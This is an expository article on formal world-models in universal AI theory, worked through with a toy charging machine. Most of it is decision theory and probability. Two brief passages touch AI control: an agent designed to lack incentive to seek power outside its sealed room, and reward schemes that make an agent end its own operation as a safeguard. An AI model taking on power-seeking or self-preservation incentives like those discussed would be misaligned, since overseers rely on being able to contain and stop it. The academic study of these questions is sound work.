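# World-models as functions from action histories to observations and rewards

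## The agent, its environment and the form of a hypothesis

In the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from reward, a world-model is a hypothesis about how an environment responds to an agent's actions. It is a function that takes the record of everything that has happened so far, together with the action the agent has just chosen, and returns a probability for each observation and reward that might follow. An agent needs such hypotheses when it does not know its environment exactly; otherwise it would only have to plan. It can compare candidate hypotheses only if they share a form.

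Elsewhere in AI, "world-model" often means something else. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) survey the definitions in *World Models* and find no settled one. Some researchers mean a learned rule for the next state and reward, others mean a general-purpose simulator, and they disagree about whether video generators such as OpenAI's Sora qualify. Such a simulator is a single trained system, and its makers judge it by how well its simulated futures serve planning and control. In the theoretical sense, a world-model is any function from action histories to observations and rewards, whether or not it is trained or accurate, and an agent may hold a great many of them at once.

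### The loop

An agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, the environment changes and returns an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses again. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis built around a software demonstration of such agents, describes this exchange as a turn-based game for two players. The observation is whatever reaches the agent's sensors, such as a camera image or a line of text. The reward is a number, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. Many authors call the observation and reward together a percept. The environment also has a state, which the agent generally cannot see.

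The set-up simplifies the world by dividing time into steps and, usually, by making the sets of actions, observations and rewards finite. It also makes every action available at every step, so a description of an environment has to specify what happens after even pointless actions, such as illegal moves in a board game.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, April 2000) gives an exact version of the loop. It models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on a tape that the environment reads, and the environment writes its replies on another. Each machine also has a working tape that the other cannot read. In every cycle, the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a reply, and the agent reads the reply. Since neither machine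 can read a symbol before the other has written it, no reply can depend on an action the agent has not yet taken. Hutter calls machines that behave this way chronological.

The agent and the environment have been symmetric so far, but reward makes them different. Hutter splits each of the environment's replies into an ordinary part and a "credit", the early name for reward. His reason is that humans will eventually play the part of the environment, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

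### The charging machine

An environment small enough to work through by hand makes the definitions easier to follow. Picture a machine with one lamp and one button. Inside it is a cell, either empty or charged, and the agent cannot see which. At each step the agent can WAIT or PRESS the button. The machine starts empty and obeys these rules:

| Action | Cell before | Lamp | Reward | Cell after |
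|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | empty | dark | 0 | charged with probability 1/2, otherwise still empty |
| WAIT | charged | dark | 0 | charged |
| PRESS | empty | dark | 0 | empty |
| PRESS | charged | light | 1 | empty |

Only WAIT can charge the cell, and it never gives a reward. PRESS gives a reward if the cell is charged, and it always leaves the cell empty. An agent that knows the rules therefore knows the hidden state after each PRESS. It becomes uncertain when it waits, because the lamp stays dark whether or not the cell has charged.

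### History and policy

A history is the finite record of actions, observations and rewards so far. Suppose the agent waits once and presses without success, then waits twice and presses again, and the lamp lights. Its history is then (WAIT, dark, 0), (PRESS, dark, 0), (WAIT, dark, 0), (WAIT, dark, 0), (PRESS, light, 1). The history does not include the state of the cell. The empty record before the first step also counts as a history. Conventions differ slightly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) starts the record with an observation instead of an action, and omits rewards because the rule for them is given in advance.

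A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, that chooses the next action based on the history. One policy for the charging machine is to WAIT if the history is empty or ends in a PRESS, and otherwise to PRESS. An agent with this policy alternates between the two actions. In each pair of steps, it earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, an average of 1/4 per step.

Waiting twice before every press does just as well. The cell stays empty only if both waits fail, which happens with probability 1/4, so three steps earn 3/4 on average, or 1/4 per step. Waiting three times does worse. The chance of a charge rises to 7/8, but spread over four steps that is only about 0.22 per step. Pressing at every step earns nothing. Tossing a fair coin between WAIT and PRESS at every step is also a policy, and it averages 1/6 per step in the long run.

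These figures show why an agent has to look beyond the next reward. Hutter gives the example of chess, where the only reward comes at the end of a won game, and a program that maximised only the reward for its next move would play very badly. Likewise, an agent using the charging machine would never have a reason to WAIT if it maximised only the next reward, and without a WAIT no PRESS can produce a reward.

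### Stochastic functions and type signatures

An ordinary function returns one output for each input, as doubling takes 3 to 6. A stochastic function returns a probability distribution over outputs. Aslanides writes ordinary functions with a straight arrow (→) and stochastic functions with a wavy one (⇝). Given a history of one WAIT and the action PRESS, the stochastic function that describes the charging machine returns probability 1/2 for light with reward 1 and probability 1/2 for dark with reward 0. For a history of two WAITs and the same action, the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. The same input always gives the same probabilities, but the percept that the agent then receives can vary.

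These probabilities can represent real chance inside the machine, but Hutter also allows the environment to be entirely deterministic, with the probabilities expressing only what the agent does not know about it. Suppose the factory tosses a coin in advance for every future WAIT and stores the results in the machine. For two waits there are four equally likely lists of results, and three of them contain at least one success. A PRESS after two waits therefore lights the lamp with probability 3/4, just as before. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a hypothesis in this form does not specify whether the world is really random.

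In programming, a type signature specifies what kinds of things a function takes in and gives out. Different functions can have the same signature. Addition and multiplication of whole numbers, for example, each take two whole numbers and return one. Likewise, a charging machine whose WAIT succeeds half the time and one whose WAIT succeeds one time in ten are different functions with the same signature. An agent that is unsure which machine it faces is choosing between two hypotheses of the same form.

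### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise the probabilities of hypotheses after an observation. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior (its probability before the observation) by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the observation. It then divides each product by the sum of these products, so that the results add up to 1. Each result is the hypothesis's new probability, called its posterior.

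Suppose half of all charging machines have a dead cell that never charges. An agent with a machine of unknown kind starts with probability 1/2 for "working" and 1/2 for "dead". It waits once and presses, and the lamp stays dark. This result has probability 1 if the machine is dead and 1/2 if it works. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the result gives 1/2 for "dead" and 1/4 for "working", and dividing by their total of 3/4 gives posteriors of 2/3 for "dead" and 1/3 for "working". A lit lamp would have shown that the machine works, because a dead machine has probability 0 of lighting it.

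Aslanides points out a hazard in this arithmetic. A hypothesis with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever the agent observes later, since any number times 0 is 0. This does no harm to the agent that has just seen the lamp light, but an agent that gave a true hypothesis probability 0 at the start can never come to believe it. The usual precaution is a prior that gives every candidate a probability above 0. An agent can apply the same calculation to whole world-models as to "working" and "dead", and so score all of them against one history.

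### Where the form comes from

In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) set out to combine two theories that each solved part of the problem of choosing actions in an unfamiliar environment. Sequential decision theory identifies the best action if the agent already knows the environment's probabilities. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, deals with unknown probabilities, but only where the predictor does not influence what it predicts. Hutter's example is weather forecasting. An agent in such an environment does not know the probabilities, and its actions change what it will see.

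The solution was to make the actions an input to Solomonoff's scheme. Each candidate environment becomes a program that reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts, and the agent averages over all such programs, giving shorter ones more weight. This agent is called AIXI. It is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly. Hutter described it at length in his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

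In the December 2000 paper, the environment is a probability distribution over the next perception, given the whole history and the latest action. Hutter does not make the Markov assumption, common in reinforcement learning, that the present state contains everything relevant to what comes next. If the complete history serves as the state, no state occurs twice in an agent's lifetime. The agent therefore has to learn from hypotheses that link different histories, because it cannot tally what happened the last time it was in the same state.

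The framework is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places "Universal AI" at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence and uses its theory as formal grounding. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define an environment much as Hutter did, as a map from a history and an action to a distribution over percepts. Their agent, however, predicts its own future reward directly, without explicit world-models. They prove that, under suitable conditions, its performance gets arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run. Every earlier agent with a comparable guarantee, including AIXI, inferred a model of its environment.

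*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) states the form compactly. The paper designs an agent that would, in the limit, have no incentive to seek power outside the sealed room in which it runs, and it begins by defining the form of the agent's hypotheses. A general world-model "has the type signature" ν: H* × A ⇝ O × R, meaning that it takes a history and an action and returns a distribution over observations and rewards. The papers of 2000 use "input" and "output" the other way round because Hutter describes the exchange from the agent's side, where an action is an output and a perception is an input. A world-model describes the environment, which receives the agent's action as input.

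## What goes into the function and what comes out

### The step form

In the signature ν: H* × A ⇝ O × R, ν (nu) is one world-model. Authors usually reserve μ (mu) for the true environment. A, O and R are the sets of possible actions, observations and rewards. For the charging machine, these are {WAIT, PRESS}, {dark, light} and {0, 1}. The sign × means all combinations, so O × R contains every pair of an observation and a reward. H is short for A × O × R, the set of possible records of a single step, such as (WAIT, dark, 0). H* is the set of all finite strings of such records. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, write this set as the union of all histories of length 0, 1, 2 and so on.

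The function outputs a single distribution over pairs of an observation and a reward. For example, after one WAIT, a PRESS lights the lamp half the time and gives a reward half the time. Separate distributions for the observation and the reward would not show whether the lamp sometimes lights without a reward.

The inputs don't include the time step, because the length of the history already gives it. A world-model can therefore describe a machine that wears out after its thousandth press, or let an output depend on something that happened at the first step. Cohen and Hutter want this freedom so that their agent can model environments that no finite set of fully observable states could describe.

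For the charging machine, only one feature of the history matters: the number k of WAITs since the last PRESS, or since the start if the agent has not pressed yet. Each WAIT leaves an empty cell empty with probability 1/2, so after k WAITs it is still empty with probability 2^(−k). For any history h that the machine can produce, then:

ν(light, 1 | h, PRESS) = 1 − 2^(−k)

ν(dark, 0 | h, PRESS) = 2^(−k)

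ν(dark, 0 | h, WAIT) = 1

All other pairs have probability 0. The first line gives 1/2 after one WAIT, 3/4 after two, 1023/1024 after ten, and 0 for a press straight after another press. These lines make up the whole world-model, which does not include the cell. The cell is part of one mechanism that produces these probabilities.

### The sequence form

A hypothesis can also give the probability of a whole run, such as the probability of five particular percepts if the agent takes five particular actions. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) defines an environment this way. For each number n, the environment contains a function that takes n actions and returns a distribution over strings of n percepts. The usual notation is ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ), where e is a percept and a is an action.

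The double bar distinguishes a world-model from an ordinary conditional probability P(e | a), which comes from a joint distribution that also gives a probability to a. A world-model gives no probabilities to actions. Leike and Hutter (2015) warn in *On the Computability of AIXI* that such functions are not joint distributions over actions and percepts, despite the name "conditional semimeasure".

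The chain rule of probability leads from the step form to the sequence form. In the five-step history of the previous section, the agent chose WAIT, PRESS, WAIT, WAIT, PRESS, and the lamp lit only at the end. The step form gives these five percepts the probabilities 1, 1/2, 1, 1 and 3/4. Their product, 3/8, is the probability of the run. In general, if hₙ₋₁ is the history of the first n − 1 steps:

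ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) = ν(e₁ | a₁) × ν(e₂ | h₁a₂) × … × ν(eₙ | hₙ₋₁aₙ)

Division leads back. The prediction for the last step is the probability of the whole run divided by the probability of the run without its last step:

ν(eₙ | hₙ₋₁aₙ) = ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) / ν(e₁…eₙ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₙ₋₁)

In the example, the first four steps have probability 1/2, and 3/8 divided by 1/2 is 3/4, as it should be.

### Action histories and whole histories

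The sequence form takes in only actions, while the step form also takes in past observations and rewards. In a simulation, those observations and rewards come from the function's own earlier outputs, so only the actions have to be supplied from outside. To simulate the charging machine, one gives the function a WAIT, draws a percept from the distribution it returns, adds both to the history, then gives it a PRESS and repeats the process. With a real machine, the percepts come from the machine instead, but they fill the same places in the history.

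*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025), which is about how to build efficient test environments for AI agents, takes this outside view. It describes an "interface" as a collection of distributions over outcome sequences, one for each sequence of actions. An agent cannot access anything behind the interface, so however clever it is, it cannot tell apart two environments with the same interface.

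The distributions have to cover whole runs, however, because separate probabilities for each step lose information. For example, a machine from the factory where half the cells are dead might receive the actions WAIT, PRESS, WAIT, PRESS. Considered separately, each press produces a reward with probability 1/4. But if the first press produces a reward, the cell must work, and the second produces one with probability 1/2. If the first fails, the probability for the second drops to 1/6. Listing 1/4 for both presses would leave out the connection that allows an agent to learn from the first press.

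### Histories of probability zero

Deriving a step prediction from the sequence form means dividing by the probability of the history so far, so the prediction is undefined when that probability is 0. For example, the charging machine cannot produce a lit lamp during a WAIT, so its sequence form gives any history that records one probability 0. Veness and colleagues therefore define step predictions only after histories with positive probability.

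The step form has no such gap, since the impossible history belongs to H* and the function must return something for it. One step function might have the machine follow its usual rules after the impossible flash, and another might keep the lamp lit forever, but both have the same sequence form. An agent that learns by Bayes' rule can ignore the difference, because if the flash does occur, the hypothesis that ruled it out falls to probability 0 and its later predictions get no weight.

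Only impossible percepts create this gap, because a world-model gives predictions for every string of actions, even those with actions the agent would never choose.

### The chronological condition

Some functions from strings of actions to distributions over strings of percepts describe no possible environment. An example is a lamp that lights during a WAIT if the next action will be PRESS, and stays dark if the next action will be another WAIT. The function describing this lamp gives a light at the first step probability 1 for the actions WAIT, PRESS and probability 0 for WAIT, WAIT. Each distribution is valid by itself, but no one could build the lamp, because it would have to light or stay dark before the agent chose its second action.

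The chronological condition excludes such functions. Veness and colleagues state it as an equation that must hold for all actions and percepts:

Σ ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) = ν(e₁…eₙ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₙ₋₁), where the sum runs over all possible last percepts eₙ

The last action, aₙ, does not appear on the right, so the sum on the left cannot depend on it. The rigged lamp violates this requirement because the sum for a light at the first step is 1 if the second action is PRESS and 0 if it is WAIT, and the right side cannot equal both. Leike and Hutter's version of the requirement is that if two infinite sequences of actions agree up to step t, the first t percepts must have the same probabilities under both. Rosas and colleagues call an interface with this property anticipation-free.

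The step form satisfies the condition automatically, because at each step the function receives only the actions up to that point. In the product above, the last factor sums to 1 over all values of eₙ, which leaves the product for the first n − 1 steps.

Records can still show a link between a percept and a later action. Suppose an agent waits whenever the lamp lights and presses again whenever a press fails to light it. Anyone who reads its records can tell from the action after a press whether that press lit the lamp. The world-model is still chronological, because the lamp influenced the later action through the agent's policy, not the reverse.

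### Actions as inputs and actions as evidence

An onlooker can also infer from an action what the person who chose it knew. Suppose an expert has a gauge that shows whether the cell is charged, and she presses only when it is. Her transcripts list actions, lamps and rewards, but not the gauge readings. Since every PRESS in them is followed by a reward, a program that has learned to predict the transcripts will assign probability 1 to a reward after any PRESS, even when only one WAIT came before it and the world-model assigns 1/2.

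Both figures are correct, but the predictor's describes what follows when this expert presses, while the world-model's describes what follows when anyone presses after one WAIT, for whatever reason. An agent without a gauge needs the world-model's figure to decide whether to press. If it relied on the predictor's, it would expect every press to earn a reward, and after a single WAIT it would be wrong half the time.

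Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two quantities side by side. With s for the hidden state, here charged or empty:

P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

Both sums run over the hidden states. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality and marks an action that someone imposes from outside, so the action is not evidence about its usual causes. The formulas differ only in the last factor. After one WAIT, the cell is charged with probability 1/2, but given that the expert presses, that probability is 1. The upper formula therefore gives a reward probability of 1, and the lower one gives 1/2.

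Philosophers disagree about which quantity should guide a rational choice. Evidential decision theory uses the upper formula, and causal decision theory uses the lower one. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that treats its entire future policy as evidence about the next percept. They call the resulting probability an "atemporal conditional" because, like the rigged lamp, it depends on actions not yet taken.

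A world-model treats the action as an input, which is safe in Bayesian inference when the policy's probabilities cancel. Cohen and Hutter calculate the probability of a history by multiplying, at every step, the policy's probability for the action by the world-model's probability for the percept. When an agent uses Bayes' rule to compare two world-models on one history, the policy's factors are the same for both and cancel, so the posterior does not depend on the policy, as Cohen and colleagues note. In the earlier example of the dead or working cell, one WAIT and one failed press led to posteriors of 2/3 and 1/3. If a separate coin toss had chosen each action, both products would gain a factor of 1/4, and the posteriors would not change.

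The cancellation fails for the expert. After one WAIT, she presses with probability 1/2 if the machine works and never presses if it is dead, so her pressing proves that the machine works. She is not a policy in the formal sense, because a policy, π: H* ⇝ A, can depend only on the history. Treating actions as inputs is justified if whoever chose them knew no more about the environment than the history contains. An agent without a gauge meets this requirement for its own actions, provided that nothing else in the environment influences its choices.

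A joint distribution over actions and percepts contains a world-model. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extract it by keeping the conditional probabilities of the percepts and discarding those of the actions, which works if every history has positive probability. To turn a world-model into a joint distribution, they add any action probabilities, such as equal ones. When an agent averages over many joint distributions, each action shifts weight towards the distributions that predicted it. They prove that, for some maliciously chosen sequence of actions, such an agent's predictions fail to converge even in an environment that returns each action as the reward. They do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself.

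### Delusions in sequence models

Language models are real predictors of transcripts, and they learn from text whose writers knew things that the text leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses what goes wrong when such a model starts to act. In its smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model of the expert's behaviour gives each box probability 1/2 of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it gives the prize probability 1. If the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random but treats the pick as if the expert had made it, so it again gives the prize probability 1, even though the chance is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

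Their remedy is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions, in Pearl's sense, and only what comes from outside as evidence. They note that control theory and reinforcement learning have always done this, using an action as an index that selects one distribution from a family. The double bar expresses the same idea, so a world-model in the standard form is not subject to this delusion.

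A five-armed slot machine illustrates how the delusion builds up over time. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. A noisy expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Ortega and colleagues had a model of this expert play twenty rounds without being given the best arm. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

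Three runs are weak evidence, but a calculation accounts for their results. If the model treats a pull as the expert's, the odds that this arm is the best, compared with any one other arm, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. Getting no reward divides them by 3. An unrewarded pull therefore still doubles the odds, so the model becomes more confident in an arm even when it repeatedly gives no reward.

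Something similar can happen in text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and outputs "Maxwell". That name becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next words. People who named an author in the training data usually knew the name, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues point out that the delusion disappears if nothing relevant is hidden, and is small if the observations soon reveal what is hidden.

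Ortega and colleagues also propose to remove it through training in which the model acts and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals the right action. Recordings of an expert cannot replace the live expert, because they no longer apply once the model acts differently from the expert in the recording. They leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

Douglas and colleagues found that a model can do without the expert if it trains further on its own attempts. They built a game in which a player opens a padlock by setting fifteen switches. Ten of the settings were the same in every game and five were random, and the experts in the training data knew them all. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learned from these games to predict success once it had set the last switches, even though it could only guess their settings. The gap between its predictions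 and the truth was 1.39, and fell to 0.18 after further training on its own games. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the extra training reduced its false confidence without adding much skill. The cancellation argument predicts the smaller gap, because the player choosing the actions in the new games had no hidden knowledge that those actions could reveal.

A related confusion concerns who will act next. In another game from Douglas and colleagues, a player lays three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, opening with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. The best opening is a diamond, because the player can follow it with two more. But players who choose at random win only a quarter of the time after a diamond, compared with half the time after a heart, so two thirds of the winners opened with a heart. A model that imitates winners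 will usually open with a heart too. It has learned the game correctly, but its predictions include the mistakes other players make after a good opening. A world-model takes the later actions as inputs, so the agent can supply its own.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) places these delusions within the wider study of imitation. It treats the hidden variable of Ortega and colleagues as a special case of hidden confounding, in which an unseen factor affects both what the learner sees and what the expert does. It compares this with a well-known problem in autonomous driving. A dashboard brake light is correlated with braking moments later, so a system that copies human drivers may learn to brake because the light is on. Most research on that problem has tried to identify the misleading signal, which is visible, whereas the expert's gauge does not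 appear in the data.

### Probabilities that sum to less than 1

So far, the probabilities of the possible percepts have always added up to 1. In the theory of AIXI they may add up to less, because its hypotheses are programs, and a program may stop producing percepts. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that no algorithm can determine which programs define proper probabilities, so AIXI has to include them all. A function whose probabilities may add up to less than 1 is called a semimeasure. The chronological condition now allows the sum over the last percept to be smaller than the probability of the run before it, but not larger.

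Suppose that one press in a hundred breaks the charging machine before the lamp can respond, ending the interaction without another percept. After one WAIT, a PRESS now leads to (light, 1) or (dark, 0) with probability 0.495 each. The remaining 0.01 is the probability that no percept follows.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies. A policy needs a new percept before it can choose again, so if none arrives, the agent sees and does nothing more. They prove that this is equivalent to the agent entering a state it can never leave and receiving a reward of 0 at every step from then on, in that any given policy has the same expected reward in both cases. Death therefore counts as a reward of 0, even though the model doesn't explicitly assign it one.

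Because of this hidden zero, subtracting 1 from every reward can change which policy is best, though normally it would not. The fragile machine breaks on average at the hundredth press. If rewards are added up until it breaks, an agent that alternates between WAIT and PRESS collects 49.5 on average, and one that presses at every step collects nothing. With 1 subtracted from every reward, the alternating agent loses 1 on each of about 100 waits and an average of 1/2 on each of the 99 presses it survives, for a total of −149.5. The agent that presses constantly loses only 99, because it breaks the machine sooner. Martin and colleagues prove this more generally for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are 0 or more, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as another action has some value. If rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

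They tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a safeguard, so that an agent would end its own operation once it became capable enough to do so. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a hazard.

An agent that has to learn about its environment faces a further difficulty, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it gives equal probability to the fragile machine and to one that is identical but never breaks. Each press it survives multiplies the odds of "fragile" by 0.99, so after 100 presses the probability of "fragile" has fallen to about 27%. This happens even if the machine is fragile, because the agent would not survive to learn from a break. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the danger on the path it follows shrinks towards zero, whatever the real danger. An agent that never takes the risky action does not get this false reassurance and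 may keep believing that the action would kill it.

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability should be read as a chance of death, since they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real one. It may be better to read it as ignorance, meaning that the hypothesis has stopped making predictions and anything might come next. An agent can then consider every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures, and plan for the worst. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst future is an endless run of zeros, so the death and ignorance readings give every policy the same value.

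They can differ if 0 is not a possible reward. In an example from the same paper, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t), so always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, and action 1 is better. If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3, and action 2 is better. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify planning for the worst, and suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 might work instead.

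## How internal state carries the history

The step form takes the whole history as input at every step, but the charging machine receives only one action at a time. Its response to a PRESS still depends on earlier WAITs because the cell keeps its charge. A machine's internal state is what it carries from one step to the next, and the past can affect a later output only by changing this state.

### Transducers

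A transducer is a mathematical description of such a machine. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, use transducers to describe communication channels with memory, and Rosas and colleagues use them to describe the environments of agents. Besides its actions and percepts, a transducer has three parts:

- a set S of internal states
- a starting distribution p, which gives the probability of each state before the first step
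- a kernel κ (kappa), a stochastic function that takes the current state and an action and returns a distribution over pairs of a percept and a next state

The kernel has the signature κ: S × A ⇝ (O × R) × S. Unlike a world-model, it takes the current state in place of the history and also outputs the next state. Rosas and colleagues also let the kernel change from step to step, but a fixed kernel has the same effect if the state includes a clock.

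The kernel gives a joint distribution over the percept and the next state because the two can be correlated. Suppose a faulty lamp lights on half of the presses made when the cell is charged, and the cell empties exactly when the lamp lights. Pressing a charged machine then leads to "light, now empty" or "dark, still charged", each with probability 1/2. Separate distributions for the lamp and the cell would also allow "light, still charged", which never happens.

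To find the probability of a run, one first supposes that the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ are known and multiplies the probabilities of the individual steps:

P(e₁…eₙ, s₀…sₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) = p(s₀) × κ(e₁, s₁ | s₀, a₁) × … × κ(eₙ, sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ)

Since the agent sees only the percepts, the world-model adds up this product over every possible sequence of states:

ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) = Σ p(s₀) × κ(e₁, s₁ | s₀, a₁) × … × κ(eₙ, sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ)

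Like the step form, the result is chronological because only the last factor contains the last action, and that factor sums to 1 over all possible values of the last percept and last state.

Rosas and colleagues use the term "world model" for the internal states and the way they change. In the theory of AIXI, a world-model is the function from action histories to observations and rewards, and those states are one mechanism for implementing it.

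### Running the charging machine

The charging machine is a transducer with two states, empty and charged. It starts empty with probability 1, and its kernel has five entries above 0:

κ(dark, 0, charged | empty, WAIT) = 1/2

κ(dark, 0, empty | empty, WAIT) = 1/2

κ(dark, 0, charged | charged, WAIT) = 1

κ(dark, 0, empty | empty, PRESS) = 1

κ(light, 1, empty | charged, PRESS) = 1

Two sequences of states can produce the earlier run, in which the agent chooses WAIT, PRESS, WAIT, WAIT, PRESS and the lamp lights only at the end. In both, the first WAIT fails to charge the cell. The cell then charges either on the third step, which gives the sequence a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, or on the fourth, which gives 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The total is 3/8, the same as the step form gave.

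In longer runs the number of sequences can grow exponentially, but there is no need to list them. It is enough to keep one number for each state, namely the probability that the machine has produced the percepts so far and is now in that state:

| Step | Action | Percept | Empty | Charged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | WAIT | dark, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | PRESS | dark, 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
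| 3 | WAIT | dark, 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | WAIT | dark, 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| 5 | PRESS | light, 1 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |

Each row depends only on the row above it. At step 2, for example, the dark lamp rules out a charged cell, so the 1/2 under "charged" disappears. Rosas and colleagues write this calculation with one matrix for each action-percept pair, and multiply the matrices in the order the pairs occur in the run.

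### One bit from a long past

A small state can carry information from arbitrarily far back. Barnett and Crutchfield's Odd NOT channel, for example, receives and sends single bits. Its state records whether the number of 1s received since the last 0 is even or odd. The channel flips the next bit if that number is odd and passes it on unchanged if it is even.

No fixed number of recent inputs can replace this state. If the last ten inputs were all 1s, the next output depends on whether the run of 1s began an even or an odd number of steps ago, and those ten inputs do not show when it began. However, the last input and output together determine the state. If the channel has just received a 1 and sent a 1, the count of 1s in the run was even before and is odd now. After any other pair, the count is even.

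Even this shortcut fails for a variant that sends a random bit whenever the count is odd. If the channel has received a 1 and sent a 1, it may have passed the bit on or sent a 1 by chance. Barnett and Crutchfield point out that no finite stretch of recent inputs and outputs is always enough to predict this channel, although its state is still a single bit. A hypothesis with a small internal state can therefore exactly describe some environments that no hypothesis limited to the last few steps can.

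### The four-tape Turing machine

Two states are enough for the charging machine, but an agent that knows little about its environment needs a way to express far more complicated hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues use Turing machines with four tapes, each of which supplies a different part of the signature ν: H* × A ⇝ O × R.

| Tape | Contents at the start | What the machine can do with it | Contribution to the signature |
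|---|---|---|---|
| Action | the agent's actions, in order | read, moving only to the right | the input A, and the past actions in H* |
| Noise | an endless row of random bits, like fair coin tosses | read, moving only to the right | the wavy arrow ⇝ |
| Work | all 0s | read and write, moving both ways | memory, so that an output can depend on all of H* |
| Output | all 0s | write, moving only to the right | the output O × R |

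A finite list of rules determines what the machine does next. For each action, the machine reads the action, computes for as long as necessary, writes some bits on the output tape and then moves its action head to the next action. When the head moves, a fixed decoding function turns the bits written since its previous move into an observation and a reward. Each percept is complete before the machine reads the next action, so the world-model is chronological.

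A program for the charging machine needs only one cell of the work tape, with 0 for empty and 1 for charged. The decoding function can turn the bit 0 into (dark, 0) and the bit 1 into (light, 1). The program has two instructions:

- On WAIT, if the work cell holds 0, copy the next noise bit into it. Then write 0 on the output tape.
- On PRESS, copy the work cell onto the output tape. Then set the work cell to 0.

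After either instruction, the action head moves one place to the right. Suppose the actions are WAIT, PRESS, WAIT, WAIT, PRESS and the noise tape begins 0, 1. The first WAIT copies the 0, so the cell stays empty and the first PRESS outputs 0. The next WAIT copies the 1, which charges the cell. The WAIT after that doesn't change the cell, and the last PRESS outputs 1. The output tape is now 00001, which decodes into the earlier run.

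The probability of a run is the probability that a random noise tape makes the machine produce it. A tape produces 00001 if it begins with 01, which has probability 1/4, or with 001, which has probability 1/8, so the total is again 3/8. Fair coin tosses can also produce probabilities such as 1/3. To get 1/3, the machine reads two noise bits, counts 00 as a success and 01 or 10 as a failure, and reads two more if it gets 11.

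Three of the heads cannot move backward, so the machine must record any old action, noise bit or output of its own that it will need later. It can store a limited amount in its "computation state", which marks its place in the list of rules. This would be enough for the charging machine, but a hypothesis about a lamp that lights only when the number of presses so far is prime requires a count that grows without limit, which the machine can store on the work tape.

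The four-tape machine is therefore a transducer with infinitely many possible states. Whenever the action head moves, the internal state consists of the computation state, the contents of the work tape and the position of the work head. The unread noise bits are not part of it, because they are random and independent of what came before.

Some machines stop reading actions and compute forever. In the theory of AIXI, the probabilities given by such a machine sum to less than 1. Cohen and colleagues instead define the world-model to output a special null observation and a reward of 0 at every remaining step, so its probabilities still sum to 1. The human operator who types the agent's observations cannot enter the null observation, so the next real observation rules out any run in which the machine has stalled.

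The advantage of this design is that the list of all four-tape machines includes the true environment if some program with access to random bits can reproduce the world's behaviour. Cohen and colleagues call this a very weak assumption. To favour some hypotheses over others, they then restrict the machine's memory during part of the computation.

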